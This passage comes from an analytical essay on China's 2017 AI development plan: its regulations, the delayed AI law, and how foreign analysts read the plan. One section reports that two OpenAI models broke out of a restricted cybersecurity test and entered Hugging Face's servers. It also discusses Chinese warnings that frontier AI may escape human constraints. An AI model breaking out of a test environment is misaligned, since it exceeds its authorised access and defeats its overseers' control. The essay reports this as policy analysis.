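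The binding rules came from another agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, credits China with the world's first detailed, binding regulations on some of the most common uses of AI. The first set, which the CAC and three other agencies signed in December 2021, covers the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see online. Users can switch recommendations off and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their rights. Companies must let delivery workers rest and may not use customers' characteristics to set unreasonable prices. They must also promote "positive energy" and be able to intervene manually in lists of top searches.

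A second set of rules, signed in November 2022, deals with "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound or video that AI generates or alters. Providers must review users' requests and the results, put a digital watermark in all such content, and add a visible label where it might mislead the public. In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI services such as chatbots. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, developed the watermark requirement further.

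Sheehan traced the provisions of the first two regulations to their origins and found that they came mostly from the Party's long-standing worries about online content, even though the timing fits the plan's schedule of non-binding principles by 2020 and binding rules by 2025. The news app Toutiao had let algorithms choose stories for its readers, which threatened the Party's ability to set a single narrative. Face-swapping videos then drew officials' attention to deepfakes. The recommendation rules borrow heavily from earlier regulations on internet content and do not use the term "artificial intelligence".

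Journalists, sociologists and technology companies also influenced the rules. The provision on delivery workers followed a 2020 magazine article that drew on research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Technology companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" because it sounded less ominous than "deepfakes".

Sheehan's account is more convincing for the binding rules. The CAC issued both drafts alone, and MOST, which was in charge of the plan, signed neither of the final versions. Toutiao would have worried the Party even without the AIDP. The plan did make AI legislation an official goal with target dates, and some of the CAC's tools resemble measures set out in it. The best example is the algorithm registry, in which companies must file basic information about certain algorithms and assess their security. But any government that wanted to regulate algorithms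 would probably start by finding out who runs them, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The plan can fairly be called the foundation of the ethical principles, but much less so of the regulations.

This origin affects what the rules can do about safety. Companies have to register an algorithm if it can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 rules leave out generative models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A dangerous model still inside a laboratory could therefore fall outside the rules that come closest to the "assessment and control" the plan promised for 2025.

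### The general AI law

China still has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed this on 4 November 2026, more than nine years after the plan.

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills to be sent to the legislature. The 2025 plan, published that May, had just a general phrase about legislation for the healthy development of AI. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) says only that the law had not moved up the list of priorities. But on 17 June 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee announced a motion for an AI law that would support innovation with state funding and favourable financial policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025).

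The legislature instead added AI to an existing law, the Cybersecurity Law. The draft amendment that reached its second reading in October 2025 proposed support for basic AI research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, along with better ethical standards, stronger risk monitoring and tighter safety regulation (Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025)). Legislators passed the amendment later that month, and it took effect in January 2026. The AI provision is rather like a one-paragraph version of the AIDP, in that it lists what the state will support and improve but leaves developers' duties to other rules.

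By the 2025 deadline, China had adopted several CAC rules, ethical norms and a clause in the Cybersecurity Law, but no law devoted to AI. Whether these count as a start on the promised system of "laws and regulations" depends on whether such a system requires a dedicated AI law. The promised capacity to control AI security is harder to judge because the plan did not define what that capacity would have to control.

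Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technology and economy. That may help explain the delay, since a broad law appeals less to leaders who think their companies are behind. It would also fit the government's renewed interest in a law in 2026, when Chinese open models were doing well. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said work on AI legislation would speed up that year. At the end of July the NDRC promised to speed up work on the "AI Law", using that name, as Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported.

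The NDRC gave more detail on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation and high-technology department, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical codes for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Separate laws would deal with data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Officials would review the rules periodically and change those that no longer worked. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) also reports plans to set up regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, and to get companies to disclose risks and report safety incidents.

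The 2017 plan already included much of this, such as supervision from algorithm design through to use. Jobs are still covered, with a promise to monitor losses and adapt social insurance. Emotional dependence on AI is a newer concern. Incident reporting is probably the most useful addition, since regulators can't learn much from accidents that companies don't report. But Wang gave no date for a draft law, and the government has made similar promises to move quickly before.

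### Models that escape human constraints

Official language about loss of control has changed much more than the law. On this subject, the State Council's 2017 plan offered only two words about robots, and did not define them. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

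The essay did not come out of nowhere. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a restricted cybersecurity test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, used the case to explain how a capable system can do harm simply by pursuing a goal it has been given. The commentary noted that the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks such fears exaggerated, but sided with those who consider the risk real. A Chinese government safety framework has also warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

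There are reasons not to read too much into the essay. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports Sheehan's view that it contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The passage on human survival is short and comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons in a paragraph about cross-border risks. The subject is also convenient for criticising the United States. Zhong Yan blames the Hugging Face incident partly on an American approach that leaves AI to the market, and Qing Yuan attacks countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

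Even so, the Party journal probably meant to print a warning about human extinction. This suggests at least that Chinese officials can now discuss the subject openly, which should make it easier to argue for safety tests of a model's behaviour as well as its content. The essay itself proposes more conventional ways to keep AI under human control, namely laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It recommends that countries begin with less sensitive topics such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

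The 2017 plan listed "robot alienation" under international cooperation, and by late 2026 there was some cooperation. China and the United States had agreed in September to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting is short and adds little about what those would be.

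## How was the plan read abroad, and which readings hold up?

Most foreign readers know the plan through the DigiChina translation. Four people finished it within two weeks of the plan's release: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military. New America published it on 1 August 2017. The US Air Force now has its own edition, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*.

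The translators disagreed about what the plan meant. DigiChina published three commentaries with the translation, and most later readings resemble one of them.

### Three readings from four translators

Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot, but a legacy of central planning". In his account, Chinese planners start from what the Party calls the "dominant contradiction", the basic tension of a historical period, and derive layers of smaller problems from it. In 2017 this was the gap between people's material needs and lagging productivity. Chinese leaders had looked to science and technology to close that gap since Deng Xiaoping's time. Their previous attempt, "informatization", meant putting government and business online and had mixed results because it served too many purposes.

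Creemers thought the AI plan also lacked a single clear goal like that of the moon landing. He called it a "Santa's list", with some phrases included only to keep rival agencies happy. He still expected the government to spend heavily on it. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because a stronger military was only one of its many aims, which also included cheaper healthcare, better city transport and more accountable civil servants.

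This reading has held up best. The AI Plus programme of 2025 is mostly about using AI at home, and the Leiden Asia Centre (2025) still explains China's behaviour abroad largely by its domestic goals. But Creemers underrated the list itself. He saw little in it about how to reach the goals apart from spending money, whereas Sheehan later explained how local officials could use it as a guide. The comparison also works less well for chips, where the government has one fairly clear aim, to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

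Triolo and Webster considered whose interests the plan served, and saw it as the work of a "waning" Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which had tied AI to nearly every other major research programme. The plan's text supports this reading. Four agencies had shared responsibility for the 2016 AI programme, but MOST is the only one of them named in the plan. Any influence MOST regained seems to have since passed to the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry.

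They also called the plan's attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". China did go on to regulate AI early, though the plan had fairly little influence on the binding rules. Planning may even have hindered AI governance. In a 2019 DigiChina collection, Karman Lucero argued that government plans, combined with political tightening, were a barrier to it.

Triolo and Webster doubted that any one country could lead in AI as a whole, partly because much of it depended on local data. A company with the world's best Chinese-language software, for example, could not necessarily sell it in other languages. That argument was reasonable in 2017 but has held up poorly, because large language models handle many languages and developers around the world now download Chinese ones. Their expectation that private companies, rather than officials, would lead has held up much better.

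Kania took the plan's ambitions most seriously. She saw a detailed programme, backed by "sustained focus and significant funding", that might let China lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States". She expected the Party to use AI for surveillance and the military to use it for command and equipment, perhaps changing the basis of military power. She warned that turning civilian breakthroughs into military ones would not be straightforward, and that Chinese purchases of foreign AI companies would cause friction.

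The predicted friction came, but China has not passed the United States overall. Kania had picked out brain-inspired computing and quantum-accelerated learning as approaches that might change the field, but China's best-known successes have come from neither. Her military forecast is harder to check because little of the evidence is public. She had hedged, though, and she soon became more cautious. In CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), she wrote that people often hyped China's rise in AI. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) found no easy way even to measure who was ahead.

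### Wording that changed the message

The translators first called the document the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018, Webster changed this to "New Generation", which is closer to the Chinese 新一代. "Next" suggests a technology still to come, whereas the State Council thought the new stage had already begun. The slip did little harm, and Pan Yunhe had also used "next-generation AI" in English. The Air Force edition uses "New" in its title and "Next" in its introduction.

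The 2030 goal matters more. It is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which Creemers and colleagues translate as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Kania's commentary uses "premier", but *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), an English report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has "a major center". Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean either "main" or "major", so readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether China was to be the leading centre or one of several.

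The rest of the State Council's text supports both readings. Its opening pages use the same two words, 世界主要, for "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. But the 2025 goal uses 主要 for AI's role as "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading, and the 2030 goals include occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology. "A leading centre" is probably the safest translation. Xinhua had reason to prefer a modest version for foreigners, though even its report has China "leading the world in AI technology and applications". Abroad, the stronger version became standard. *China's Quest for AI Leadership* (2018), from India's Takshashila Institution, for instance, also refers to the world's "primary" centre.

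The plan clearly limits its 2025 goal to making "some technologies and applications" (部分技术与应用) world-leading. Yet Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017), published the week of the release, gave 2025 as the date for becoming a world leader in AI. Reuters was working quickly and had no full English text. A full translation was available by December 2017, when the analyst Gregory Allen wrote that China had announced it "would lead the world in AI technology by 2025" (CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017)). The mistake moved the plan's main goal from 2030 to 2025.

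### Did the plan aim at AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Whether one concludes that the Chinese government was already pursuing AGI in 2017 depends partly on how one reads the plan's item on mathematical models (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). Creemers and colleagues translated this as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", rendering 通用 ("general") as "common" and 数学 ("mathematical") as "data".

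In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a Jamestown Foundation brief, Johnson (2025) reads the plan's term 通用人工智能 as artificial general intelligence (AGI), its present meaning. In his view, the plan made general intelligence a research target, which later became an explicit policy goal. If he is right, the State Council had adopted AGI as a research aim more than five years before ChatGPT was released.

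The Chinese can be read another way. 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can mean either mathematical models of general AI or general-purpose mathematical models for AI. Elsewhere in the plan, the drafters use the word for computing methods, chips, software and technical standards, always in the ordinary sense of "general-purpose" or "common". That favours the second, more modest reading, although "common AI" is a poor translation of either. The item also comes at the end of a list about big data, and the phrase appears nowhere else in the plan.

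Johnson's other evidence from 2017 is weaker. He cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but in machine learning this normally means only that a system works well on examples it hasn't seen before. He also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" AGI by name, even though he has just quoted the term from the plan. The plan's goal of hybrid systems that approach or exceed human intelligence is better evidence of high ambitions, though it concerned people and machines working together.

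Johnson's evidence is stronger from 2020, when MOST, the education ministry and Beijing's city government backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI. But some of the later evidence has the same ambiguity. In June 2025 the industry ministry asked for 通用大模型, "general large models", to be used alongside models for particular industries. Johnson counts this as part of the pursuit of AGI, but the term could as easily mean ordinary chatbots and similar systems. The 2017 plan allowed for AGI research, but the evidence that AGI was already a policy goal then is weak.

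### From a plan to a race

The Chinese government denied that the plan was directed at other countries. Li Meng, the vice minister who briefed the press on it, said it was not aimed at challenging the international status of "certain countries", according to Xinhua. He said the plan reflected China's own needs. A vice minister would probably have said this whatever the plan's purpose, and the plan does call AI a focus of international competition. Still, the plan never mentions the United States, and most of its tasks are domestic.

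The best-known American response came in November 2017 from Eric Schmidt, who chaired both Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a board advising the US military on innovation. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he told the audience that he had read the plan and found it "pretty simple". He said that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that the Chinese government had said so itself.

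Only the 2020 part of Schmidt's summary is fair. The State Council did not promise that China would be better than the United States by 2025, and a world-leading industry in 2030 need not be a dominant one. But Schmidt was mainly arguing for changes at home. He called it a "Sputnik moment" and asked for a national AI strategy, more money for basic research, and visas for talented scientists from countries such as Iran. He did not mind whether fear or a wish to lead brought these changes about, and said "I don't care how we get there." Some of these policies would also have helped his company, and he said openly that he wanted the Iranian scientists to work for Alphabet and Google.

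Schmidt's own forecast was much milder than his summary of the plan. Asked about the next five years, he assumed that the United States would keep its lead and that China might "possibly" draw level by the end of that period. He found it hard to see how China could have moved ahead by then. But Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented his summary of the plan as his own prediction, though it also noted that he disliked the term "arms race". The Washington Examiner's *Google*, another report on the talk, attributed the ambition to China's military and said that China planned to overtake the United States as soon as 2020.

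MacroPolo reported in early 2018 that senior American officers and AI entrepreneurs had also cited the plan as proof that the United States was falling behind in this century's "space race". The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* later described an AI race that the United States "can and must win". Schmidt became chairman of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and he was still discussing how to win in the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021).

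The plan's influence on American policy is most clearly visible in the chip export controls of October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, explaining the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), noted that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030". This is evidently the AIDP's goal in its strongest translation. It shows that American officials used the plan to justify the controls, but not that they would have acted differently without it. The rule also cites China's rapid progress on supercomputers, and the Obama administration had already restricted chip exports to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015.

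The race reading was right that China's leaders wanted to lead in AI and saw it as a competition between countries. China has also become America's main rival in AI. The timetable was wrong, since the best American models were still ahead at the end of 2026. However, the export controls were meant to slow China down, so this isn't a clean test of the original warning.

### How far behind was China?

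In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, published the most detailed reply to the race reading, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Ding (2018) set out to correct four myths: that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council's plan, that China's approach was top-down and monolithic, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that people in China hardly discussed AI ethics and safety.

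Ding was clearly right about the first two. To test the claim about winning, he built an "AI Potential Index", which is a simple average of each country's estimated share of the world total for four drivers of AI.

| Driver | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
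| Average | 17 | 33 |

China thus had about half of America's AI potential. Many people argued at the time that China's enormous supply of data would make up for its weaknesses. Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level, though his figures give a little over five times.

The index is crude, and Ding presented it as a first attempt. He measured data by the number of mobile phone users, which is a weak indicator of the data's quality or who can use it, and his research score relied partly on conference papers from 2015. Hardware accounts for much of the gap, and without it China's score would be about three quarters of America's. This emphasis on hardware makes the index look better in hindsight, because chips became China's most serious constraint, but it was a poor guide to how quickly Chinese companies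 would catch up in models.

On ethics and safety, Ding pointed to a November 2017 book by researchers at the internet company Tencent and a government institute. They discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference on beneficial AI held in California that year, and called for strong regulation and "controlling spells" on AI. Ding admitted that Chinese contact with foreign safety researchers was limited. Only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked at a Chinese institution. Rules and official warnings issued since then have made the fourth myth very hard to defend.

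Allen repeated the error about 2025 in 2017 but later gave a more careful account. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met foreign ministry officials, military researchers and company executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he wrote that American commentary differed greatly from the facts as he had come to understand them.

Some of what Allen heard supports reading the plan as part of a race. He concluded that China's leaders, including Xi, believed leading in AI was critical to future military and economic power, and wanted to depend less on foreign technology. A study by Tsinghua University described a race of "two giants", China and the United States. But officials told Allen that they worried about an arms race. One feared that countries would attack each other more readily if machines did the fighting. A scholar at a military think tank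 favoured something like arms control for AI, though he thought it would be hard to monitor.

Chinese officials had good reason to sound peaceful to an American analyst, so their private remarks are weak evidence. The public evidence Allen cited is less reassuring. An executive at a large Chinese arms company predicted that on future battlefields "there will be no people fighting", and a Chinese manufacturer had sold armed drones with considerable autonomy to the United Arab Emirates. At the United Nations, China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have had little effect. Allen did not conclude that the officials were lying, since countries have often regretted arms races while taking part in them. His evidence supports Kania's expectation that the military would pursue AI, but it doesn't show how well the weapons worked.

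Allen was less careful when he wrote that China's leadership already considered the 2020 industry goal met by mid-2018. He based this on the Tsinghua study, but a university's view is not necessarily the government's. The study also found serious weaknesses. China had 977 top AI researchers, compared with 5,518 in the United States, and lacked strong core technology in hardware and algorithms.

Two of Allen's forecasts have held up. He expected chips to become the main area of AI competition outside the military, and Chinese companies to narrow the gap in many parts of the chip market. He also observed that American restrictions on chip sales, first to the supercomputing centres and then to the telecoms company ZTE, had strengthened Chinese leaders' belief in self-reliance. American officials cited China's ambition when they imposed much broader controls in 2022, and those controls gave Chinese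 leaders another reason to pursue it.
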